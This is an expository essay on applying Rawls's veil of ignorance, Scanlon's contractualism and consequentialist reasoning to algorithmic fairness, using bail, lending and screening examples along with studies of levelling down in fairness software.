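Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, ask a model's designer to imagine being one of the people it will judge, without knowing which one. They give each person a benefit, *b*, which is higher the better the prediction is compared with what the person deserves. Their measure is the average of

b^α

over everyone, where α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α means more aversion to risk. If α is 1/2, for example, raising someone's benefit from 0.25 to 0.36 adds 0.1 to their utility, while someone who starts at 1 has to reach 1.21 to gain as much.

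The table compares four models, each affecting five people. The last column gives the sum of the square roots of the benefits. This ranks the models in the same order as the average square root would, because every model affects the same number of people.

| Model | Benefits | Total benefit | Lowest benefit | Total utility (α = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 4 | 0.8 | 4.47 |
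| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.42 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 | 0.78 | 4.98 |

When two models have the same total benefit, the measure ranks the more equal one higher, so it ranks A above B and C above D. But it also ranks D above A. One person gets 0.02 less under D than under A, and each of the others gets at least 0.1 more. Someone who cared only about equality would have to choose A, a choice that seems hard to justify.

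Maximin also selects A, because 0.8 is more than 0.78. The measure belongs to a wider family that includes something close to maximin as an extreme case. Heidari and colleagues cite results in economics that derive this family from a few requirements:

- If everyone becomes better off, the measure must rise.
- It must not matter which person has which benefit.
- People whose benefit is the same under two models must not affect the comparison between them.
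- Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number must not change the ranking.

Every continuous measure that meets these requirements ranks models by adding up *b*^α if α is positive, ln *b* if α is 0, or −*b*^α if α is negative. As α becomes more negative, the worst-off person's term comes to dominate the sum.

A beats D only if α is extremely low. At such values, D's other four people hardly affect the sum, so A wins roughly when 0.78^α is greater than 5 × 0.8^α, which happens once α is below about −64. Someone with an α of −64 would rather have a benefit of 0.81 for certain than toss a coin for either 0.8 or a million.

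The measure is therefore much closer to Harsanyi than to Rawls. It uses a veil of ignorance, but the person behind it treats every position as equally likely and maximizes expected utility. An α below 1 makes her cautious, but not in the way Rawls's argument requires, because large enough gains for other people can still outweigh any loss.

The second requirement also means that the measure doesn't take group membership into account. Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size. One model gives half of each group a benefit of 1 and the other half 0.5. Another gives everyone in one group 1 and everyone in the other 0.5. The measure ranks the models equally, since a person who doesn't know who they will be has a 50% chance of getting 0.5 under either. Heidari and colleagues say one could extend their approach to groups. But the veil gives a designer no reason to do so unless a loss is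 worse for each person when it falls on their whole group.

### What happened when researchers used it

Heidari and colleagues tested the measure on the COMPAS data and on data about crime in American communities. For COMPAS, they gave a defendant a benefit of 0 if the model wrongly predicted reoffending, 1 if the prediction was right, and 1.5 if it was wrong in the defendant's favour.

With these values, the measure is always highest when everyone is released. In the running example, the tool correctly classifies 1,615 of the 2,000 defendants, wrongly flags 105 and misses 280. If α is 1/2, the average utility is about 0.98. Releasing everyone raises it to about 1.08, because nobody gets 0 and 700 people get 1.5. The researchers therefore used the measure as a constraint, looking for the most accurate model whose average utility was at least a chosen minimum.

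As this minimum rose, accuracy fell, benefits became more equal, and differences in error rates between groups shrank. On the COMPAS data, being male at first counted against a defendant, but at higher minimums it counted in his favour, which gave men high benefits too.

The results for other fairness definitions differed between the two datasets. In the COMPAS data, violations of individual fairness eventually disappeared, because the model gave almost everyone the good prediction. In the community data, violations fell at first and then returned to their original level. There the model met high minimums mainly by adding the same amount to every prediction, which leaves the differences between people's predictions unchanged. Statistical parity followed a similar pattern.

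Heidari and colleagues regard their measure as a practical way to limit inequality. The results support this, but some of the improvement is automatic. If a court releases everyone, it cannot wrongly detain more people from one group than from another. Releasing everyone benefits defendants, but it shows little about how to choose when the court has to detain somebody.

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a different formula to cover the ground between Harsanyi and Rawls. If ℓ is the harm a model does to each person, the designer minimizes

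(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λℓ))

The formula gives nearly the average harm when λ is close to 0, and nearly the harm to the worst-off person when λ is very large. Suppose one model does no harm to three people and 4 units of harm to a fourth, while another does 2 units to each. The first has the lower average harm, but the second does less harm to the worst-off person. The first model scores better under the formula if λ is below about 0.55, and the second scores better if λ is above that.

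On several real datasets, Rigobon found that more complex models could reduce both the average harm and the worst harm, so a designer doesn't always have to sacrifice one for the other. Rigobon also concedes that the people behind this veil, unlike Rawls's, know what counts as a harm to them. It is an open question whether they would still choose Rawls's principles.

### Which veil suits an algorithm?

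Rawls designed the original position for a single choice about a whole society. Someone who uses it to choose a model has to adapt it, and each adaptation can change the result.

One difficulty is how much caution the choice calls for. People detained needlessly can lose their jobs or homes, so the designer of a bail tool has good reason to be cautious. A bad music recommendation, by contrast, wastes a few minutes, while a surprising one may introduce a listener to a new favourite. Under maximin, the system would suggest only music that the listener was almost certain to like. Designers can also revise most models, and when small decisions recur often, gains and losses tend to average out. A national law about AI is closer to the choice Rawls had in mind, but even there, too much caution could mean giving up large benefits.

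It also matters who might be behind the veil. A chooser who knows that she will be one of the 2,000 defendants has no selfish reason to want any detention tool. But people outside the courtroom have a stake in the decision too, as Aziz Huq argued about error rates. The tool in the running example flags 525 people, of whom 420 would be arrested again. Suppose each of those 420 would have robbed one other resident of the city. A chooser who might be any resident then has a slightly greater chance of being detained than of being saved from a robbery. If she maximizes expected utility, she should accept the tool only if being robbed is more than 1.25 times as bad as going to jail. Most people would probably say it isn't, but they might answer differently if the crimes were violent assaults.

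The boundary is harder to draw for a hiring model, which affects applicants most directly but also affects their future colleagues and the firm's customers and owners. Rawls avoids this problem because his principles apply to everyone in a society.

Anyone who wants to use the difference principle must also decide who the least advantaged are. Suppose 1,000 homeowners each pay $90 for fire insurance. Ten houses burn down, at a cost of $10,000 each. Using a model, the insurer approves nine of the claims and wrongly refuses the tenth. The refused homeowner has lost $10,090, which is $90 more than anyone would have lost without insurance. If the least advantaged person is whoever ends up with the least, then under maximin, having no insurance is the better choice.

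According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls meant to give priority to the total or average benefits of a group that includes more people than the very worst off. If that group is the ten people whose houses burned down, they lose an average of $1,090 with insurance and $10,000 without it, so insurance is clearly better. This is the sensible answer, but it depends on choosing the right group. For a bail tool, the least advantaged might be the defendants it wrongly flags, the racial group with the worse average result, or the poorest people in the city, and each choice could favour a different tool.

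The last difficulty is that most fairness definitions compare probabilities, which Rawls hides from the people in his original position. If one tool wrongly flags 1 in 100 innocent defendants and another wrongly flags 50 in 100, the worst outcome under both is to be wrongly flagged, so someone who knows only the possible outcomes has no reason to prefer the first tool.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a thinner veil, behind which people are uncertain about their own future role but may know how likely each outcome is. This veil is more useful for choosing between tools, but it removes ignorance of probabilities, one of Rawls's three conditions for maximin, and so makes Harsanyi's rule more attractive. A Rawlsian can still reject Harsanyi's rule when the worst outcomes are intolerable, because Rawls came to think that ignorance of probabilities was the least important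 condition. But for most everyday models, the other two conditions don't hold either.

### Fair decisions that add up badly

Suppose a designer solves these problems and applies maximin to every model separately. The overall result may still be worse for the least advantaged. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raises this objection. Two decisions that affect the same two people, Maya and Tom, are enough to show the problem:

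| | Equal option (Maya, Tom) | Unequal option (Maya, Tom) |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 3, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Second decision | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Total | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |

Maximin selects the equal option both times, because the worse-off person gets 3 rather than 2. Maya and Tom end up with 6 each, but choosing the unequal option both times would have given them 8 each. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, had already pointed out that two unfair distributions can cancel out and that two fair ones can be unfair when combined.

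The example depends on each person losing once. If the second decision had also offered 2 to Maya and 6 to Tom, the unequal options would have left her with 4 and him with 12, and maximin would have protected her.

Something similar applies to large populations. Suppose people face ten decisions, each a choice between 3 for certain and an equal chance of 2 or 6. Taking the certain option every time gives them 30. If the chances are independent, gambling every time gives them 40 on average, and only about 5% end up with less than 30. Even the worst-off fifth average about 31. But if the same people lose every time, half the population ends up with 20.

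Real decisions are probably somewhere in between. A bad credit record can lead a lender, a landlord and an insurer to turn down the same person, so their decisions are not independent. This makes inequality in each decision more worrying than the example of Maya and Tom suggests. But it doesn't show that applying maximin to every model produces maximin overall, because a society might help that person more through taxes and benefits than by changing each model.

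A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), criticizes the limits of Rawls's philosophy and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may reduce inequality more effectively than changing the models. These policies could well do more for the poorest people than a small change to a lending model. But a bank can't introduce them, and it still has to decide which applicants to approve.

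### Do Rawls's principles apply to algorithms at all?

Rawls would not have been surprised that maximin fails when applied to single decisions, because he intended his principles for the "basic structure" of society, which includes its constitution, legal system, forms of property, economy and family. Within that structure, people and organizations may mostly pursue their own aims. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) builds on this restriction to question whether an algorithm can be fair at all.

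Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems now belong to the basic structure, which Gabriel sees as a set of systems in which people and technology interact. Courts use risk scores in decisions about bail and parole, governments use algorithms to decide who receives welfare, and banks use them to decide who can borrow.

Gabriel finds two reasons in Rawls for applying principles of justice to an institution, and thinks both apply to these systems. First, many individually acceptable transactions can gradually produce large inequalities unless institutions correct them, and algorithms that allocate credit and public services now influence whether this happens. Second, the basic structure of society has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's lives. A credit score can even help cause the default it predicts, because lenders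 charge more to borrowers who seem risky, which makes those borrowers more likely to default.

If Gabriel is right, the difference principle is not the only requirement that applies. Rawls also holds that citizens must be able to know and accept how major institutions work. On this view, the makers of such systems should test them before use and explain their performance in ordinary language, and a company's private goals alone do not justify using one in a public role. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, also applies Rawls's idea of the basic structure to digital technology and argues that regulation alone cannot deal with the power of the companies that provide it.

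Gabriel makes a good case that these systems are a matter of social justice, but that doesn't mean each system must satisfy maximin. Tax law belongs to the basic structure too, and a fuel tax may be acceptable even if it hurts some poor drivers, as long as the whole system of taxes and benefits treats them well. *Transparency as design publicity* describes Rawls as judging institutions by the results they generally tend to produce, not by each decision, and compares his principles to an algorithm's design goals. A government that wanted to apply the difference principle would still have to examine its welfare, credit and housing systems together.

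This makes the principle much less useful to someone designing a single model. An exception might be a system that set everyone's taxes and benefits at once, since its designers would control much of the distribution.

### What people choose in experiments

In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began running experiments that put real people behind something like a veil of ignorance. Groups of five students learned about four rules for distributing income, and each group tried to agree unanimously on one. The researchers then used the chosen rule to select a pay scale and randomly assigned the students to places on it.

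Three invented pay scales show how the main rules differ:

| Pay scale | Lowest pay | Average pay | Which rule selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $40 | Highest average |
| 2 | $15 | $35 | Highest average with a minimum of $12 |
| 3 | $17 | $22 | Highest minimum (the difference principle) |

The fourth rule maximized average pay while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest pay. Of 81 groups, about 78% chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, 12% the highest average alone, and 9% the limit on the gap. Only one group chose the difference principle.

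In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues reported five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, of how people choose a rule for an AI assistant. Participants belonged to groups in which some members were in a better position to gather resources than others. They chose whether the assistant should maximize the group's total or give priority to the worst-off members. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

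Participants who did not know their position were more likely to prioritize the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this, and they mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. They were also more likely to keep to their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some could have gained by choosing differently.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Weidinger and colleagues' participants were not offered a rule that maximizes the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Some of those who gave priority to the worst off might have preferred that rule, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did.

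Neither experiment tests Rawls's argument directly. Participants knew their own values and stood to lose a little money, whereas people in the original position don't know their values and are choosing the terms of their whole lives. A student who accepts a small risk of low pay for an afternoon might refuse the same risk of lifelong poverty. Rawls also uses the original position to work out what follows from convictions about fairness that people already hold, rather than as a vote, and those convictions could be mistaken even if everyone shared them.

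The experiments are still relevant to part of Rawls's theory, because he requires principles that real people could willingly live by. If people keep supporting a rule after learning that they will lose something under it, that is some evidence that they could willingly live by it. The popularity of a guaranteed minimum also fits the philosophical objection that maximin gives little reason to prefer the difference principle once everyone's basic needs are secure.

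A guaranteed minimum is easy to define for pay but not for bail. For bail, it might mean that a court never jails anyone whose risk is below a certain level, or that it compensates everyone it detains needlessly. People who wanted such a guarantee would still have to agree on what it should include and how much danger to others they would accept to provide it.

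## Which decision rules could an affected person reasonably reject?

Behind a veil of ignorance, one chooser imagines being either the man in jail or the victim of the man the court released. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead asks how we could justify a rule to each of them separately. His theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In his theory, people know their own circumstances, and they consider others because they want to be able to justify their actions to them.

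### Comparing complaints one at a time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that I may object to a principle because of the burden it puts on me, but my objection fails if every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else. People must object on their own behalf, so they cannot add their complaints together. In one of Scanlon's examples, we can either save someone from electrocution or let millions of people watch a sports match without interruption. A large enough audience might outweigh the victim in a utilitarian sum. A contractualist compares the victim with one viewer at a time, and the victim's complaint is far stronger than any viewer's.

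A complaint must also be generic, meaning that the person making it speaks for anyone who might be in a similar position. This is the explanation in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026), which tries to formalize Scanlon's test for household robots. A defendant can object on behalf of anyone a tool wrongly flags, but not because of a personal quirk.

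A person can object to a principle on grounds other than lost well-being. Suppose one principle assigns burdens by race and another assigns the same burdens at random. Someone who is burdened loses just as much under either principle, but he can also object to the first because it treats his race as a reason to burden him.

### Wrongful detention against crime

Scanlon, his followers and his critics mostly argue about cases involving lifeguards, vaccines and mines. Applying the theory to a bail threshold, as in the running example, goes beyond what they defend.

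Suppose the court has detailed risk scores and raises the threshold for group A only:

| Group A | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 19 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.8% |
| Released and arrested again | 200 | 300 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 91% |

The false positive rate now almost matches group B's 3.75%, but the other two rates no longer equal B's. The change spares 56 people a needless stay in jail and leads to 100 more arrests. Suppose each of those arrests is for a crime with one victim.

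If the crimes are bicycle thefts, a man who loses his job and home while in jail has a stronger complaint than any victim, even if 10,000 bicycles are stolen. If one of the crimes is a murder, the victim's complaint is stronger than any detainee's, however many people are detained. The totals matter only if the strongest complaints on each side are equal. In that case Scanlon favors the larger group, here the 100 victims over the 56 detainees, although critics dispute his argument for this.

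Refusing to add up harms across people is too rigid when the harms are close in size, as a month in jail and a robbery may be. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) discusses a compromise called partial aggregation. On this view, many somewhat smaller harms can together outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. A court could then weigh needless detentions against robberies without counting the irritation of everyone who reads about the robberies.

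People in group B can make a third complaint, that the court now holds them to a stricter standard because of their race. A higher threshold for both groups would answer this complaint, but it would release more people in B who would be arrested again, and their victims would have complaints too.

### Before the event or after it

The complaints so far have come from people who know what happened to them, but when a court chooses a threshold, nobody knows whom it will harm. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the actual harm (the *ex post* view) or by the person's risk beforehand (the *ex ante* view).

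Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying |
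| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already identify die |

On the ex post view, we should choose the first vaccine, because some children will almost certainly die under the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick disagrees. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. We can tell every child that we did what was best for them given what we knew, which we could not tell the 1,000 children whom the third vaccine was certain to fail. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, and credited Frick.

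The difference between the second and third vaccines resembles the difference between a tool whose errors might fall on anyone and one whose errors fall mainly on a known group. On the ex post view, the difference between the tools doesn't matter, because a man whom the court jails needlessly loses the same amount whether he is one of 75 or one of 19. This view therefore doesn't support any of the group measures.

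False positive rates matter on the ex ante view because, if all we know about a man is that he belongs to group A and would not be arrested again, his chance of being jailed needlessly is the group's false positive rate. The higher threshold cuts that chance by about 11 percentage points. In a city of 100,000 people, 100 more victims raise each resident's risk by 0.1 percentage points. A resident's complaint is therefore weaker than his unless the crime is more than about 110 times as bad as needless detention. This supports reducing the highest false positive rate, which is close to what equalized odds requires for false positives.

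The conclusion depends heavily on how we describe the man's position. With the same score, he would fare no better in group B under a common threshold, as Long pointed out. If we include his score in the description, his complaint is therefore about how high the threshold is, not his group's error rate. Contractualism requires us to describe positions generically, but it is unclear whether the right description is "an innocent member of group A" or "a person with this score".

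It also matters whether the danger is spread across many people or falls on one. The 156 people whom the court newly releases have an average risk of 64%. Suppose one of them, with that average risk, is accused of beating his former partner, and she is the only person he is likely to attack. She faces a 64% risk of assault, while there is a 36% chance that jailing him would be needless. Her complaint is stronger than his unless needless jail is nearly twice as bad as the assault.

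### What critics say about judging by risk

Frick's view gives little weight to small risks spread over many people, even when they add up to many deaths. In another of his cases, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped, or spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, because someone facing certain death has a stronger claim than someone whose risk would fall by two percentage points. But the same reasoning applies if there are 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save about 20 of them. Frick accepts that his theory goes too far here and must be combined with other principles, such as concern for overall well-being. The bail example has the same problem, since each resident's complaint would be ten times weaker in a city of a million people, though there would still be 100 victims.

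Rüger's main objection is to how Frick's view treats ignorance about who will be harmed. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, causing each of those hostages a minor but permanent injury. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we should save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so we can't tell who is in the weak one. If a minor injury reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, we should now let one person die to spare 25 others a minor injury. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

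Missing data on race is an algorithm's equivalent of opaque boxes. A court that never separated its errors by group would find that it wrongly flags 105 of the 1,300 people who would not be arrested again, or 8.1%. The 15% risk in group A would be hidden, and so would the group's special complaint. Frick has a partial answer, because he defends acting in ignorance by appealing to reasonable limits on the resources institutions must use to find out more, and comparing error rates takes few resources. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would instead discount complaints by objective risk, so a court's ignorance alone would not weaken them. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities, understood as physical facts, exist.

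People harmed by a rule that was justifiable beforehand may still be owed compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive it. This gap is serious for bail, where someone detained needlessly can lose his home. Compensation would be hard to arrange, though, because a man in jail cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

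Some contractualists combine the two views. Frances Kamm's ambulance cases make this attractive. A city may let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, but many people think the city may not forbid a driver from braking for a pedestrian she can see. Similarly, a court might set its threshold by looking at risks and still require a judge to hear each defendant before detaining him.

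### Reasons that everyone could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies the demand for justification directly to algorithms. He considers a bank whose software refuses a customer a loan. If the bank is accountable to her, it must justify the decision and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. If the bank's own standards determine what is adequate, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's standards do, she could reject even an accurate and responsible system.

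Binns appeals to public reason, the idea that rules must rest on principles all reasonable people can share, such as equal basic liberty, and not on controversial doctrines. In an example from the philosopher David Estlund, even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, this would not entitle anyone to coerce atheists on Catholic grounds. The requirement applies to complaints as well as decisions. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion and new software stops doing so, tenants of that religion cannot reasonably object to losing their advantage.

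Public reason rules out bad justifications, but it probably can't settle the COMPAS dispute, because reasonable people who care about both reliable flags and equal error rates can still disagree about which matters more.

They may also disagree about evidence. Binns mentions a European insurance case in which being a woman was correlated with careful driving but was not its real cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) for the related worry that statistical information may be the wrong basis for decisions about someone's future crimes. If so, equalizing the tool's errors would not adequately justify the decision to a defendant.

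### A right to know why

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers and used its results in deciding whom to fire. Teachers could not find anyone to explain the scores. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh draws on Scanlon's theory to argue that people could reasonably reject such an arrangement. It threatens their interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers telling decision-makers what they need, adapting their conduct to the rules, and challenging mistakes.

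The argument applies to institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Vredenburgh compares these people to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of, so he cannot defend himself or obey the rules. The right to explanation must also impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. It would require institutions to explain their rules, the reasons for them, and the causal patterns behind decisions across the population, with free experts to help those affected.

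No group measure protects this interest. Two bail tools could have identical error rates even if only one lets a defendant discover that it counted another man's arrest against him. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg reply that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their objection is stronger for minor decisions than for bail, where the stakes are high and the defendant cannot take his case elsewhere.

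### Refused by every lender

An explanation may reveal that a decision was arbitrary. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant named Jamila, who would have repaid it, because several Jamilas in the training data happened to default. Suppose also that the name is not a proxy for race. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness, Creel and Hellman (2022) think the arbitrariness is not itself a moral problem. It can become one if every lender uses the same model, because Jamila then cannot borrow at all. Different models can also shut her out if their developers trained them on the same faulty data.

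Contractualism can explain why this matters, though the explanation is an addition to their argument. Suppose ten lenders assess the same 1,000 creditworthy people, and each wrongly refuses 100:

| | Refused by one lender | Refused by all ten | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall on different people | 1,000 people | 0 | 1,000 |
| Errors fall on the same people | 0 | 100 people | 1,000 |

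Every lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who checked them separately would see no difference. But an applicant with nine other offers has little to complain about, while one with none may be unable to buy a home. Each lender can say it made no more mistakes than before, so the complaint is against the whole arrangement, and a regulator may be the only body able to answer it.

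### Does the test presuppose fairness?

Critics object that contractualism is circular. If a person can reject a rule because it is unfair, we must know what fairness requires before we can apply the test, which makes the test redundant.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists reply that people may not give "it is unfair" as a reason for rejecting a rule. They may cite only how the rule treats them. Whether the rule is wrong depends on how their complaints compare with those that others would have under the alternatives. Someone who rejects a racist rule, for example, objects that it gives weight to an inappropriate distinction, not that it is unfair overall.

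This works well for burdens such as jail or assault, which we can describe without mentioning fairness, but less well for the racist rule, because calling a distinction "inappropriate" already seems to involve a judgment about fair treatment. The same difficulty arises for the man in group A. His time in jail is a burden, but he also complains that people like him in group B are less likely to go there. A critic of COMPAS would count that gap as a further burden, while Hedden and Long would say that it does him no additional wrong if the court uses the same standard for everyone. We have to settle that disagreement before we know how strong his complaint is, and so before we can compare it with other people's complaints, as Scanlon's test requires.

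## Is equality between groups worth having when it leaves people worse off?

If a gap between groups is bad in itself, closing it should be worth something even when nobody benefits. Suppose a diagnostic model misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 patients in one group and 150 of 1,000 in another. A hospital could equalize the error rates by corrupting the model's answers for the first group until it misdiagnosed 150 of them too. This would add 100 wrong diagnoses in the first group and prevent none in the second.

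Philosophers call it levelling down when a change makes groups more equal by leaving some people worse off and nobody better off. Many treat it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, arguing that a change that is better for nobody cannot improve an outcome in any way. A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, has to favour such a change, but few people hold that view. Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they can say that the change is better in one respect and worse overall. They still have to decide how much well-being to give up for equality, and people who use standard fairness software often make that decision without noticing.

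### How the software closes a gap

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call a loss to a better-served group "levelling down" if it isn't needed to help a worse-served one. In a version of their lung-cancer example, a screening tool catches 90% of future cancers among white patients and 70% among Black patients. The hospital raises the rate for Black patients to 80% by flagging more of the uncertain cases, but stops there because flagging more would cause too many false alarms. To equalize the rates, it would have to lower the rate for white patients to 80%, and the tool would miss another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer.

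Software lowers one group while raising the other because developers usually ask for the most accurate model that makes the groups equal. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy only slightly if the model was unsure of it, and both groups contain such cases. Moving the groups towards each other therefore loses less accuracy than raising one all the way to the other's level.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In each case, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the disadvantaged group's figure rose and partly because the other group's fell. Fairness reports usually give only the size of the gap, so a user would not see that one group had become worse off.

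They tested whether such losses were avoidable by replacing equality with a "minimum rate constraint", which requires every group to reach a certain rate. On census income data, this raised women's rate of favourable predictions to men's without lowering the men's. This result is for the training data, so it shows what is possible more than how well the method works on new people. The constraint also reduced accuracy more than the usual method did. If a favourable prediction led to a loan, some of the extra borrowers would default.

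### What later tests found

Fairness methods in image recognition can leave every group worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that the existing methods they tested on photographs of faces lowered accuracy even for the worse-served group. Large neural networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the training data contain hardly any accuracy gap between groups to correct, and the gap appears on new images. A method that makes the network less accurate on new images can still shrink the gap if the better-served group loses more accuracy.

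Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared such methods with an ordinary model whose settings they had tuned carefully. The table counts the results for four methods on seven image datasets:

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served group gains | Both groups lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on randomly altered copies of the images | 7 | 0 | 0 |
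| Learn similar representations across groups | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalize the gap between groups | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the worst-served group | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The researchers had chosen each method's settings to avoid harming either group where possible, so the last two rows are discouraging. The approach in the first row, which isn't a fairness method, was the most reliable way to help both groups, yet the performance gap widened on five of the seven datasets. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the ordinary model on those five.

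Predictions from tables of records, such as credit files, follow a different pattern. In *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues applied eight methods for reducing bias to 32 tasks with one protected attribute each. In the 256 combinations, the disadvantaged group's share of favourable decisions rose significantly 164 times and fell 8 times. The advantaged group's share fell 133 times. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off and contrast it with levelling down.

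Their next experiment undermines that contrast. When they applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone, that group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and accuracy stayed about the same. The advantaged group's losses were therefore mostly unnecessary, which makes them levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense. Applying the method to only one group did worse on statistical parity in 16 of the 32 tasks and better in only one. It also raised the overall share of favourable decisions by about one percentage point more than the original method did, so it can't be used where the number of places is fixed.

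The problem also occurs in practice. To comply with a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers advertisements for opportunities. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the change reduced the disparities measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer of these advertisements. For such cases, *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that combines the gap between groups with how well each group fares.

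### Judging a rule by its effects

A consequentialist would judge a rule by its effects on people and would not value parity for its own sake. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue for this approach in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), as do Dallas Card and Noah Smith in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020). Card and Smith admit that effects are uncertain, that people value them differently, and that adding them up across people is controversial.

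The two ways of equalizing false positive rates in the running example show the appeal of this view. Releasing 281 people in group A with long records would spare about 56 of them needless jail time and lead to about 225 more arrests. Jailing 150 people in group B with short records would prevent 60 arrests and put 90 people in jail needlessly. Both policies achieve the same parity, but the second leaves the man in A who complained about the gap no better off and puts more people in B in his position.

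Lily Hu and Yiling Chen showed in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2020) that tightening a fairness constraint can make both groups worse off. A small example shows how. Suppose a lender must use the same cut-off for everyone and has 100 applicants from each group:

| Credit score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Lender's expected gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 29 | $88 |
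| Medium | 40 | 30 | $40 |
| Low | 30 | 41 | −$200 |

The lender approves everyone with a high or medium score, which is 70% of A and 59% of B. A regulator then limits the gap in approval rates to five percentage points. The lender could comply by approving everyone, but that would lose money, so it approves only the high scorers, 30% of A and 29% of B. The regulator wanted to help group B, but 30 people in B have lost their loans, along with 40 in A.

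With separate cut-offs, the lender could comply by refusing six of the medium scorers in A. That would do far less damage, but B would still gain nothing. Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" model violates the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone is better off under one option, that option is better. Someone therefore has to check whether a fairness constraint hurts people, because the lender chooses among the permitted rules for its own reasons. The result doesn't show that fairness constraints usually do hurt people.

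### When every stakeholder would prefer another policy

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* illustrates a more general result with a college that has a limited number of places. The people with a stake in admissions want more graduates and may also want more students from an under-represented racial group. The theorem allows them to disagree about how much to value diversity, but it assumes that they rank the applicants within each group in the same order and agree about which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room. It also assumes that the value of admitting different applicants varies smoothly, without large clusters of applicants at the same value.

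Under these assumptions, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every possible population, if a policy satisfies one of several causal definitions of fairness, the college could adopt another policy that every stakeholder would prefer. These definitions include path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness, and counterfactual equalized odds. The latter requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not.

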